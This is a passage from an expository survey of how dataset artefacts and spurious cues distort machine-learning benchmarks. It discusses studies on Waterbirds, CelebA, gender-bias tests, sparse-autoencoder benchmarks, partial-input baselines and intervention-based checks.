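| Internal | Does the variable of interest cause the result, or does something else? | The artefact causes A's lead |
| External | Does the result hold in other domains or in real use? | A's lead vanishes where the artefact is absent |
| Statistical | Do the methods of analysis support the claim? | A significance test makes the wrong ranking look certain |
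| Construct | Do the task and the metric capture the phenomenon? | Even without the artefact, the items test the wrong ability |

Gevers and colleagues treat dataset artefacts as a problem of internal validity. They treat test texts written by language models as a problem of external validity, because such texts are often biased and may not represent more complex tasks. A false caption written by ChatGPT can cause both problems, since its style may give away the answer and also differ from the captions a model would process in use. They define construct validity more narrowly than Messick, whose concept of construct-irrelevant easiness also covers artefacts. Whichever labels are used, fixing one problem may leave the others. For example, removing the artefact would restore B's lead but would not make the items a good test of anything broader.

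As with the pasted dogs, adding more items doesn't remove the distortion. A's lead of 0.04 over B is about two standard errors on 1,000 items, which many researchers would accept as a real difference, and more than six on 10,000 items.

The survey also cites a 2024 study by Alzahrani and colleagues, in which small changes to MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, moved models up or down the rankings by as many as eight places. If many models have similar scores, eight places may correspond to a small difference in score, but people choosing a model from a leaderboard often rely on the order.

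### Benchmarks that disagree with each other

Researchers have proposed many training methods to stop models from relying on false cues, and several benchmarks to compare these methods. If the benchmarks all measured the same thing, they should rank the methods similarly. Bell and colleagues checked whether they do, using results Yang and colleagues published in 2023 for 22 methods. The score is again accuracy on the group that a model handles worst.

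Methods' scores on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with their scores on CelebA and negatively with their scores on NICO++. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer of a trained network on data balanced between groups, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++. A ceiling on the scores can't explain this, because the scores were about equally spread out on Waterbirds and NICO++, though they averaged 78.4% on the first and 37.8% on the second.

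A possible explanation is that the false cue adds little to the difficulty of NICO++, as its low K indicates. In the formula, qu is close to zero, so a method that lowers u can improve accuracy very little on NICO++ and may reduce it through side effects. The exact placings are less reliable than the general disagreement. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, a different method, LISA, came first on Waterbirds.

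Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a benchmark of this kind.

- **ERM failure.** Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), should produce a model that does clearly worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is no problem for the methods to solve.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores.
- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

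They measured the first two as standard deviations, between groups and between methods. For convergent validity, they treated benchmarks with a similar K as similar. They correlated each benchmark's scores with those of every other benchmark and measured how steeply the correlation fell as the difference in K grew. A higher value is better.

| Benchmark | Material | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
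|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Birds pasted onto land or water | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | The same, with urban or rural scenes | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | Portraits of celebrities | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| MetaShift | Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | Objects in front of varied backgrounds | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

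The two benchmarks made of composite images have the highest convergent validity and also meet the other criteria, so inserting something into the material does not by itself invalidate a benchmark. Waterbirds avoids the fault of the pasted dog photographs because its builders pasted every bird, land birds and water birds alike. Cut-out edges therefore appear in both classes and do not predict the label. The background does predict the label, but it is the cue the benchmark is supposed to test.

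The top score needs qualification. Bell and colleagues built Citybirds as a copy of Waterbirds with different backgrounds, to check that their method would treat the two alike. Each is therefore compared with a near-copy that has the same K, which probably raises the convergent validity of both. Agreement between benchmarks also can't reveal a fault that they share. Waterbirds scores well below CelebA and CheXpert on discriminative power.

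A benchmark can be unsuitable for a study without being badly made. MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, had a convergent validity of −0.04. Bell and colleagues criticise the researchers who adopted it to study false cues, because its builders had designed it for another purpose.

To test whether K is useful in practice, Bell and colleagues treated each of eight datasets in turn as a new problem. They picked the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K, and compared it with methods picked by averaging over benchmarks. The closest benchmark gave the best or joint best choice in five of the eight cases. The gains over averaging across all benchmarks were at most about 2 percentage points. On MetaShift, the chosen method scored 72.3%, while the method picked by averaging over only the valid benchmarks scored 80.0%. K evidently explains only part of why benchmarks disagree.

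### A pasted cue and a natural one

CelebA shows how strongly a cue that nobody inserted can affect a ranking. The task is to decide whether a person's hair is blond, and only 6% of the blond celebrities are men. A model can therefore do well on most photographs by classifying men as not blond. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) collected the following results in *SAGE* while testing a new training method. The third method, gDRO, gives extra weight during training to the groups on which the model does worst.

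| Training method | Waterbirds: average / worst group | CelebA: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.8% / 73.2% | 95.5% / 44.6% |
| DFR | 93.3% / 92.9% | 91.3% / 88.3% |
| gDRO | 92.0% / 89.9% | 93.9% / 88.9% |

On CelebA, ordinary training had the highest average accuracy of the methods Luo and colleagues compared, but it misclassified more than half of the images in the worst group. Ranking the methods by average accuracy would therefore put first a method that depends heavily on the false cue.

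We can use the formula to estimate how heavily a network relies on the cue. In the worst group, the cue is present in every item and points to the wrong answer, so q is 1, a is 0 and the score is (1 − u)θ. If we take DFR's result as an estimate of θ, a network with ordinary training follows the cue on about 21% of these items in Waterbirds and 49% in CelebA. The estimate is crude because a network trained with DFR may still use the cue to some extent. But it agrees with K, which is also higher for CelebA.

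Luo and colleagues suggest another difference between the two. DFR needs a small set of images balanced between groups, which researchers usually build using labels for the false cue. The new method, SAGE, does not need those labels. It sorts the training images into clusters of similar images, then uses an image generator to produce the same number of new images for each cluster or group of similar clusters. Luo and colleagues ran DFR with a set balanced using labels and with generated sets of three sizes.

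| Benchmark | Worst-group accuracy with the labelled set | With generated sets |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.7% | 84.1% to 88.6% |
| CelebA | 62.8% | 79.5% to 82.6% |
| MetaShift | 69.5% | 62.6% to 73.4% |

The labelled set did better on Waterbirds and clearly worse on CelebA. Luo and colleagues argue that the labels fully describe the inserted cue in Waterbirds, since each background is either land or water. Natural cues are more varied. Portraits with the same label can differ in many ways that influence a model, and balancing the labels doesn't remove those differences. If this is right, a benchmark with an inserted cue favours methods that depend on labels for that cue.

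The CelebA result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Luo and colleagues used a simplified version of DFR that omits the original's repeated sampling and regularisation. With those steps, DFR reaches 88.3% on CelebA, a higher score than any of the generated sets achieved. Much of the gap could therefore come from the simplified procedure. On MetaShift, whose cues are also natural, only the largest generated set beat the labelled one.

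### Bias scores that depend on the setting

Some benchmarks measure whether a vision-language model treats men and women differently. The model answers neutral questions about photographs of people, such as whether the person is friendly. The bias score is the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women.

This score can differ from zero even if gender has no effect on a model's answers. Suppose a model is asked whether the people in photos would make good teachers, and it answers "yes" for 60% of those photographed indoors and 40% of those photographed outdoors. If 70% of the women and 50% of the men in the benchmark are indoors, the model will answer "yes" for 54% of the women and 50% of the men. The gap of 4 percentage points comes entirely from the settings.

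Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, looked for such effects in four benchmarks of real photographs. They first trained classifiers to predict a person's gender from one kind of information at a time. Guessing would be right half the time. Classifiers given only a list of the objects in the picture were right 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and those given only its brightness were right 50% to 60% of the time.

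Then they edited the photographs and measured the bias again. They blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, blurred the background, shifted the colours or changed the brightness. In a check, human viewers still recognised the person's gender in at least 99.5% of the edited images. The table shows what happened when they blacked out objects in FACET, one of the four benchmarks. It gives the size of each gap in percentage points, regardless of direction.

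| Model | Original | 10% of objects hidden | 20% hidden | 30% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 0.65 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| EAGLE | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.62 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.73 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 1.70 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.47 |

Hiding 20% of the objects moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased of these models to the second most biased. In image search, slightly blurring the backgrounds replaced nine of one model's top ten results for "a photo of an unkind person".

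Hirota and colleagues mostly report relative changes, which make the effects look larger than they are. Blurring the background in another benchmark raised LLaVA-OneVision's score by 166%, but only from 1.13 to 3.01 percentage points. Three of the models in the table started within 0.07 points of each other, so Qwen2-VL's first place already meant little. The reversal is good evidence against ranking models by such small gaps, but weaker evidence that the models' real biases differ from the measured ones.

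The edits are themselves inserted features. Photographs rarely contain black patches, and a model may react to the patch as well as to the missing object. Changing the brightness had little effect on the scores, but this doesn't rule out a reaction to the patches, because a brightness change leaves no strange-looking region in the picture. Black patches of the same size placed away from the objects would be a better control. Hirota and colleagues did find that edits to features more closely associated with gender tended to change the scores more. The correlation was 0.31 for models that answer questions and 0.54 for CLIP and similar models, so other factors account for much of the variation.

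The associations between gender and setting were in the photographs before anyone built a benchmark from them, so they are not synthetic artefacts. Real material can distort a score in the same way, and in this case inserting synthetic material may even reduce the distortion. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks built from computer-generated faces remove many background cues, but warn that image generators add their own biases.

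### Testing a metric against known answers

Insertion is most useful when the right answer can't be known any other way. Sparse autoencoders break a language model's activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature represents something people can understand. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect tests, many of which are collected in SAEBench.

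*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked some of these tests on artificial activations, which a program produced by adding up features from a known list of 16,384. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders, each with room for 4,096 features, on these activations and measured how closely their learned features matched the true ones. He also built a perfect autoencoder directly from 4,096 of the true features. A good test should give higher scores to better autoencoders.

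He examined three kinds of test this way.

- **Sparse probing** measures how well a simple classifier can recognise a concept from a few of the autoencoder's features.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** disables the features most important for one class, such as a profession, and checks that this harms the recognition of that class more than of related ones.
- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier trained on data with a false cue, for example where all the doctors are men. It disables the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears.

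The table gives the rank correlation between each test's scores and the true quality of the 35 autoencoders. The correlation is 1 if the test ranks them in the right order and −1 if it reverses the order.

| Test | Number of features used or disabled | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the concepts |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 |
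| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 100 | −0.15 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 |

With 500 features disabled, spurious correlation removal tended to rank better autoencoders lower. Even with the usual 10 disabled, it ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Researchers could not have discovered this on a real language model, because nobody can build a perfect autoencoder for one. Model organisms also provide a known answer, but training them can leave traces that help the tool being tested.

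The correlations depend on how the artificial activations were designed. When Chanin changed how often the features occurred or how much their strength varied, the correlation for spurious correlation removal at the usual setting ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Each correlation comes from only five trained autoencoders, so part of the range is probably due to chance.

Results from a real model, Gemma 2 2B, support the main criticism. Chanin trained four autoencoders on its activations and tested them repeatedly during training. With 500 features disabled, scores on targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal fell as training went on, although the autoencoders should have been improving. At the usual setting, the spurious correlation removal score still fell for two of the four.

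Sparse probing did well on the artificial activations, but it is an incomplete test. Almost every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99 when the concept was a single feature it had room for, even though the autoencoders' true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing also tests only the half of the autoencoder that detects features. When Chanin scrambled the half of a Gemma autoencoder that turns features back into activations, the score barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857.

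## Checks for finding an artefact

Chanin could expose faulty tests because he had a perfect autoencoder to try them on. Builders of ordinary benchmarks have nothing comparable, so they must look for artefacts less directly. Some checks show that a model can predict the answers without the intended signal, and others show that inserted items differ recognisably from natural ones. Neither result proves that the model under test relies on the artefact. Showing that it does takes a separate check and usually more work.

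### Predicting the answer from part of the item

The text-only models that chose captions without seeing the photograph were partial-input baselines, meaning models given only part of each item. Such baselines became prominent in 2018 through work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowdworkers had written the hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues and, separately, Poliak and colleagues trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on both sentences, yet Gururangan and colleagues' classifier was right 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels. The workers had tended to use certain words when they wrote contradictions, and the classifier had learned them.

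Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe how to build a partial-input baseline. The builder chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test item down to that part, trains a new model from scratch on the shortened training items, and tests it on the shortened test items. A new model is needed because one trained on complete items might fail only because part of the input is missing. Reading the items can't replace this test, since each hypothesis looks ordinary by itself and the pattern appears only across many of them.

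### How far above chance

A baseline's score will differ a little from chance even if the benchmark has no artefact. If chance is p and there are n items, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

On a benchmark of 500 four-option items, random guessing scores 25% on average, with a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. A baseline that scores 31% is about three standard errors above chance, which luck alone would produce roughly once in a thousand tries. With only 100 items, the standard error is 4.3 points and the same 31% would be unremarkable.

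A statistically clear result can still concern few items. Suppose the baseline gets a share s of the items right without guessing and picks at random among four options on the rest. Its expected score is s + 0.25(1 − s), so a score of 31% implies s = 0.08, or 40 of the 500 items. The same calculation for the 67% on SNLI, which has three labels, gives about half the dataset.

Chance is also higher than one divided by the number of options if some labels are more common than others. *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence* (Shao, 2026) derives a set of labels for HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. A model given only the questions was right on 97.5% of 600 test items. This is weak evidence of a severe artefact, because 578 of the items have the same label and a model that always gave that label would score 96.3%.

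### Patterns that need both parts

A partial-input baseline can't detect a pattern that spans both the part of the input it is given and the part that is withheld. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a code word to each premise and each hypothesis in SNLI, so that the two words together determined the label.

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
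| A in the premise | Supports | Neither | Contradicts |
| C in the premise | Contradicts | Supports | Neither |
| E in the premise | Neither | Contradicts | Supports |

Each row and each column contains all three labels, so one code word alone gives no information about the answer. If the items consist only of code words, a model that sees just the premise or just the hypothesis can't beat chance, but one that sees both can get every item right without understanding a sentence.

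To look for such patterns in the real SNLI, Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% for a model given the full premise and hypothesis. Researchers had regarded the items that the hypothesis-only model got wrong as the "hard" part of the dataset, and the gain equals 15% of them. In one item, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the extra word is "camera". The model now correctly chose "contradicts", apparently because the training data contain several examples of children smiling at cameras.

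People do smile at cameras, so the extra word is some evidence against crying in real scenes too. Feng and colleagues count the link as an artefact because the word looks useless to a person, but it is a synthetic artefact only to the extent that it is stronger in SNLI than in reality, which they did not measure. Their general conclusion doesn't depend on this example. A failed baseline rules out one pattern in one part of the input, at least for that model, and the dataset may contain others.

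### Training on the test set

Most benchmarks for models that process images or video have no training set, so their builders can't follow the four steps. They usually run a blind test instead, giving an already trained model the questions without the images or video. This measures what the model can already answer from general knowledge, but not what a model could learn from regularities in the benchmark.

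*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Test-set Stress-Test, a four-step check that covers those regularities.

1. Remove the images or videos, and keep the questions, the answer options and the correct answers.
2. Divide the items at random into k groups, typically five.
3. Train a language model on all groups except one and have it answer the questions in the remaining group. Repeat this with a fresh copy of the model for each group.
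4. Record a bias score s(x) for each item x, and average these scores to get a score for the whole benchmark.

For a multiple-choice question, s(x) is the probability the model gives to the correct option. For a question with a numerical answer, it reflects how close the model's answer is to the correct one. The model never trains on an item it has to answer, so it can improve only by learning something that carries over from other items.

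Brown and colleagues compared the scores of Qwen2-7B, a small language model, before and after this training. Two of the benchmarks they checked, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, consist mostly of questions generated from templates. VSI-Bench questions are about indoor scenes in videos, such as how many chairs a room contains, and CV-Bench questions are about still images. MMMU questions require specialist knowledge from many subjects. MMStar's builders selected questions meant to require the image, so it serves as a control.

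| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | 13.6 | 34.0 |
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 | 21.9 | – |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 | – |

The GPT-4o column counts correct first choices, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

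In a blind test without training, Qwen2-7B scored almost the same on MMStar (24.2) and the multiple-choice half of VSI-Bench (25.5). Training raised the VSI-Bench score more than twice as much as the MMStar score, a difference the untrained test would have missed. Some regularities are specific to a benchmark, and a model can use them only after seeing other items from it. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, for instance, have the answer 2. In the CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases and bookcases in none of 42.

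MMMU is the opposite case. GPT-4o answered more than half of its questions without the pictures, but Qwen2-7B learned little from the other items. The correct blind answers therefore seem to come from knowledge the models already had. To prevent this, a benchmark builder needs questions that require the picture, since balancing the answers would not help.

A model under evaluation may train on data from the same generator as the test set, even if it does not train on the test set itself. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to write 10,000 questions about different scenes and trained LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the videos, and from 25.9 to 44.7 without them. A developer who saw only the scores with the videos could easily conclude that the model had become much better at understanding space. For a finished model that has not been trained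 on such data, the ordinary blind test is the more relevant check.

### How reliable the stress test is

It is risky to read much into small gains, such as the 5.4 points on MMStar. Part of any gain can come from learning the answer format. On CV-Bench, many of the untrained model's replies began with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave them the credit expected from guessing. If they had marked these replies wrong, the gain would have been 18.4 points instead of 13.1. Repeated runs on CV-Bench also produced gains ranging from about 13 to 18 points. The result on MMMU depends on the scoring rule too, with a gain of −0.7 points when measured by the probability of the correct option and 5.4 by the share of correct first choices.

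Several questions can be about the same scene, and a random split may put some of them in the training groups and others in the test group. The model could then learn about the scene rather than the template. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene in the same group, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

Brown and colleagues also built a faster version with a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, using hand-chosen features. It trains in seconds on an ordinary processor and shows which features it relies on. For VSI-Bench questions about the size of an object, nearly all the importance falls on one feature, the average size of that kind of object in the training groups. Dishwashers, for example, hardly vary in size, so a model can answer without watching the video. This is not a synthetic artefact, because dishwashers in real kitchens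 hardly vary either, but Brown and colleagues deliberately count every such pattern, whatever its origin.

Inserted features can accidentally reveal the answer. For example, a table of average sizes reveals part of the answer for a test item if that item was included in the averages. Brown and colleagues recommend shuffling the correct answers in the test group and checking that none of that group's features change.

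The language model and the random forest picked largely different questions for removal, so the benchmark score is more dependable than the bias scores of single items. The item scores are better used to decide which questions a person should review first.

### Telling inserted items from natural ones

The builder can also train a classifier, without using the answers, to distinguish inserted or edited material from natural material. If the classifier does no better than chance, it has detected no trace of the editing.

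How much a detected trace matters depends on the task. In a needle test or a test of an auditing tool, the task is to find the insertion, so any trace helps directly. In most other benchmarks, a trace matters only if it is also related to the correct answer. The cut-out edges in Waterbirds, for example, are unrelated to the correct answer.

Wang (2026), in *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, reports such a classifier for a benchmark of candlestick charts. A candlestick chart shows each period's opening, closing, highest and lowest prices as a bar with thin lines above and below it, often with the trading volume underneath. Some traders read certain shapes as signals. Wang claims only that a vision-language model presented as able to analyse such charts should respond to these signals, not that they make money.

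To test this, Wang edited real price histories into matched pairs. In one pair, for example, the first chart's price ends above its recent range on high volume, which counts as a signal that it will rise. The second chart is identical except that the last price falls back into the range and the volume is low. Another part of the benchmark contains charts without inserted signals, where nothing predicts the outcome.

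The classifier could distinguish histories with inserted signals from those without (AUC 0.93), so a model's answers might depend on traces of the editing. The models scored near chance on the inserted signals, so the artefact could have caused their failure, but it can't have inflated their scores, which is the usual worry.

### Overlap weighting

Wang responded by giving more weight to the edited charts that look natural. Let X be the recorded background features of a price history, such as its summary statistics, and let e(X) be the estimated probability that a history with these features contains an inserted signal. Each pair gets the weight

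w(X) = 1 − e(X).

A pair that the classifier recognises with a probability of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, while a pair that could equally well be natural gets 0.5. The method works only if at least some edited histories have backgrounds that also occur among natural ones. Weighting also reduces precision, since the 351 weighted pairs carried about as much information as 208 equally weighted ones.

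Weighting changes which pairs count, but it doesn't remove the artefact from them. Wang writes the difference between a model's responses to the two charts in a pair as

D = ζ(X) + a(X) + noise,

where ζ(X) is the response to the signal and a(X) is the response to the artefact. The weighted average estimates the mean of ζ(X) + a(X) among natural-looking pairs. It equals the response to the signal only under a further assumption, for instance that the artefact affects both charts equally and so cancels out. Nothing in the weighting can test this assumption. The classifier also knows only the features that Wang recorded, and the charts may have other marks.

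Wang measured performance with a pairwise score and an AUC. The pairwise score is the share of pairs in which the model raises or lowers its forecast in the direction the signal implies, with ties counting as half. The AUC compares forecasts across different charts. Random guessing would score 0.5 on both. The table shows four of the seven models.

| Model | Pairwise score: unweighted → weighted | AUC: unweighted → weighted |
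|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.430 → 0.405 | 0.512 → 0.316 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.444 → 0.427 | 0.488 → 0.308 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.504 → 0.508 | 0.482 → 0.313 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.499 → 0.481 | 0.478 → 0.330 |

Wang concludes that the models' failure is stable, because they still don't recover the signals. This is fair for the pairwise score, but the AUC fell sharply in all seven models, from around 0.5 to between 0.31 and 0.34. By Wang's own reasoning, we would expect a material change if the backgrounds had influenced the result.

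The pairwise score is less affected by background differences because both charts in a pair have the same background. The AUC compares charts with different backgrounds, including different past trends, and the models follow trends. If the signals in natural-looking charts oppose the trend more often, the AUC would fall, but Wang doesn't report whether they do.

### Tracing a prediction to the training data

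The checks so far examine the benchmark, but finding out which features a particular model uses requires examining the model. One approach starts from the model's mistakes. Pezeshkpour and colleagues developed training-feature attribution, which identifies words in the training data that contributed to a prediction.

It combines two older methods. Feature attribution highlights the words of a test item that mattered most for the prediction. Instance attribution finds the training items that influenced the prediction most, but leaves the user to guess what in them was influential. If I(z, xᵢ, yᵢ) is the influence of a training text xᵢ with label yᵢ on the prediction for a test item z, one version of the combined method computes the gradient

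∇ₓᵢ I(z, xᵢ, yᵢ),

which measures how much the influence would change if each word of the training text changed slightly. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels the post "yo! that's sick" as toxic. Instance attribution might retrieve the training post "shut up!", and the combined method might then highlight the exclamation mark.

In the full procedure, the user collects test items that are difficult for the model, applies the attribution methods to them, looks for words or patterns that recur among the highlights, and then changes the suspected cue to see whether the predictions change.

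The best combined method ranked a number from 1 to 10 among its top five words for 99% of the film reviews that contained a rating. The best feature attribution method did so for 78%, and instance attribution alone did so for none. But other combined methods ranged from 48% to 98%, and someone searching for an unknown artefact wouldn't know which one to trust.

The combined method has a clearer advantage when the artefact is a relation between words. Some language-inference models tend to predict "supports" whenever the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. In test items built to expose this tendency, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so highlighting words in the test item doesn't reveal it. Training items also contain words that aren't repeated, so the tendency is visible if the highlights fall mainly on the repeated ones.

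The final stage is essential because a highlighted word may not affect the model's predictions. In a hate-speech classifier, Pezeshkpour and colleagues masked the suspicious tokens one at a time. Masking "@" changed 10.5% of the predictions for posts that contained it, and masking "!" changed 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random token. In a reading test with yes-or-no questions, they changed "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X different from Y?" This should reverse every answer, but only 23% of the predictions changed.

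Nine graduate students also tried the methods on models with planted artefacts. They correctly identified 47% of the artefacts with the combined method, 32% with feature attribution and 4% with instance attribution. The combined method requires access to the training data and the model's inner workings, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models. It also requires test items on which the artefact misleads the model, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues consider the hardest to obtain.

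### Planted artefacts and natural ones

A related method for images requires less idea in advance of what the artefact might be. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, compute a heatmap for each image, showing which pixels contributed to its classification, and then automatically sort the heatmaps into groups. A group whose heatmaps highlight a caption in the corner, for example, would point to an artefact. A person still has to judge what each group means, but doesn't have to look through every heatmap.

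Anders and colleagues also warn that planted artefacts are easier to detect than natural ones. Typically, the experimenter adds a trigger to images from many classes and switches their labels, as Bareeva and colleagues did with a green box. The trigger is then the only thing that explains the new label, and the images look out of place in their new class. A natural artefact usually appears alongside genuine features of the right class. The model can also use those features, so the artefact has less influence on its answer and the image does not stand out.

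Success with planted artefacts can therefore overstate how well a detection method works, much as testing an auditing tool on an easily readable model organism makes the tool look better than it is. The student experiment has the same weakness, because the planted words largely determined the labels in the training data.

### Changing one thing and watching the answer

The most direct test of use is to change a cue and leave everything else alone. Wang proves that for strongly linked features there may be no alternative. In real markets, breakouts usually come at the end of a trend, so a model that follows the trend and a model that reads the breakout give the same answers on most charts. Let ε be the share of charts on which they differ. An audit of m unedited charts will then misjudge at least one of the two models with a probability of at least

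(1 − mε)/2,

whatever statistic it uses. If the models differ on one chart in 10,000 and the audit uses 1,000 charts, the probability is at least 45%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

Matched pairs avoid this problem because the two charts have the same trend and differ only in the signal. The three open models gave identical forecasts for both charts in 86% to 96% of pairs. The four commercial models reacted more often, but only 36% to 46% of their reactions were in the right direction. Many of the wrong reactions came from pairs in which the price rises at the end on low volume. The rules treat this as a bad sign, but the models apparently followed the visible rise.

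To test whether the models rely on the trend, Wang also varied how the trend relates to the outcome. The outcome tended to continue the trend in one set of charts and to reverse it in another. Every model's AUC was at least 0.40 higher on the first set.

A null result from an intervention is informative only if a model could have detected the change. As a control, Wang trained a model on the signals, and it reached a pairwise score of 0.91, so the edits are visible enough to learn. Wang also changed the price data before drawing the chart, so no blurred or blacked-out region reveals the edit, unlike the patches in Hirota and colleagues' photographs. Finally, Wang edited the part of a chart that a model had named as its evidence and compared the effect with that of an equally large edit to an irrelevant part. Editing the named evidence had barely more effect than editing the irrelevant part,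 and in some models it had less.

*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) makes several simple changes to multiple-choice questions. One replaces every word of the question with a placeholder, which removes the content but keeps the format. A model that still answers well must be using the options. Another adds the phrase "(Score: 10/10)", which has no bearing on the answer, to the question. Any reaction to it shows a general sensitivity to irrelevant text, not an artefact in the benchmark.

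A third change replaces the wrong options with the names of unrelated cities. This deliberately creates an obvious artefact, because only the correct answer now fits the question. If models still get an item wrong, the stored answer may be incorrect or the question unclear. Song and Park send such items to a human reviewer instead of rejecting them automatically, because the replacement itself can also cause failures.

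### A detectable trace without measurable use

*When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) examines GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions for reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for correct answers. The dataset's builders blanked out a passage in a real document and had a language model write wrong replacements. Because the correct option is always original text and the wrong options are always synthetic, a model could learn to recognise the original text instead of reasoning.

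Xin first trained a classifier to separate correct from wrong options using five surface features, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. Its AUC was 0.562 overall, 0.584 for mathematics and 0.583 for science, but only 0.416 for programming.

Xin looked at ten programming items and found that the wrong options were copies of the correct code with one small change, such as "<" in place of ">". Options this similar should give an AUC close to 0.5, but the classifier scored 0.416, which is too far below 0.5 to be an accident with this much data. Perhaps the classifier learned a pattern from the other subjects that is reversed in code. Near-copies with opposite labels could also have been split between the training and test data, which would push a flexible classifier towards the wrong label. Logistic regression, a simpler classifier, scored 0.503 on code.

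To test whether a model uses the trace, Xin made a second version of the training data. A language model rephrased every option, correct or wrong, so that all of them went through the same process. It changed only names, comments and layout in code, because free rephrasing might have repaired the planted errors. Xin then trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, one on each version, and tested both on 900 new items.

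| Test items | Trained on original data | Trained on rephrased data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.3% | 29.9% |
| All options rephrased | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| All rephrased except one wrong option | 19.1% | 20.7% |

Xin measured reliance on the trace as the drop from the second row to the third. The model trained on the original data could have learned the shortcut, but it was no more easily misled than the other model. Its drop was 2.1 points, compared with 2.7 for the other.

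This measure is flawed because the unchanged wrong option was also written by a language model. It lacks the human style of the original text, so a learned preference for that style would not lead a model to choose it. The drop from the first row to the second is a better measure, because rephrasing removes the human style from the correct option. That drop was 7.1 points for the model trained on the original data and 6.6 points for the other model. The half-point difference is well within the range of chance, so Xin's conclusion still holds.

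The result is still weak because each model was trained only once, for 60 steps. Guessing would have scored 25%, and models that barely learned the task had little opportunity to learn a shortcut. Xin acknowledges that longer training might change the outcome. The experiment is mainly evidence against a shortcut that a model learns almost immediately.

### Low predictability without use of the evidence

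The opposite mistake is to clear a benchmark because a simple check finds little. Shao considers benchmarks in which a model should answer from supplied evidence, such as a passage, and compares two measures. The first is the ratio

R = A_meta / A_full,

where A_meta is the accuracy of a rule that looks only at metadata, such as the type of question, and A_full is the accuracy of a system that gets everything. The second is

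ΔE = A_full − A_shuffled,

where A_shuffled is the system's accuracy after each item has received the evidence from another item, with the question and the correct answer unchanged. If the system uses the evidence, ΔE should be well above zero.

Suppose the metadata rule is right 45% of the time and the full system 70%, so R is 0.64. If the system still scores 70% with shuffled evidence, the 25-point difference must come from something in the question other than the evidence. Shao built a synthetic version of HotpotQA that behaves this way, with an R of 0.643 and a ΔE of zero. None of the natural benchmarks in the study had this combination, so the example shows that wrongly crediting the evidence is possible, but not that it is common.

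Shuffling has its own pitfalls, as the results for SNLI and FEVER, a benchmark for checking claims against Wikipedia, make clear.

| Benchmark | ΔE with a simple word-based classifier | ΔE with transformers |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −0.01 | 0.26 to 0.37 |
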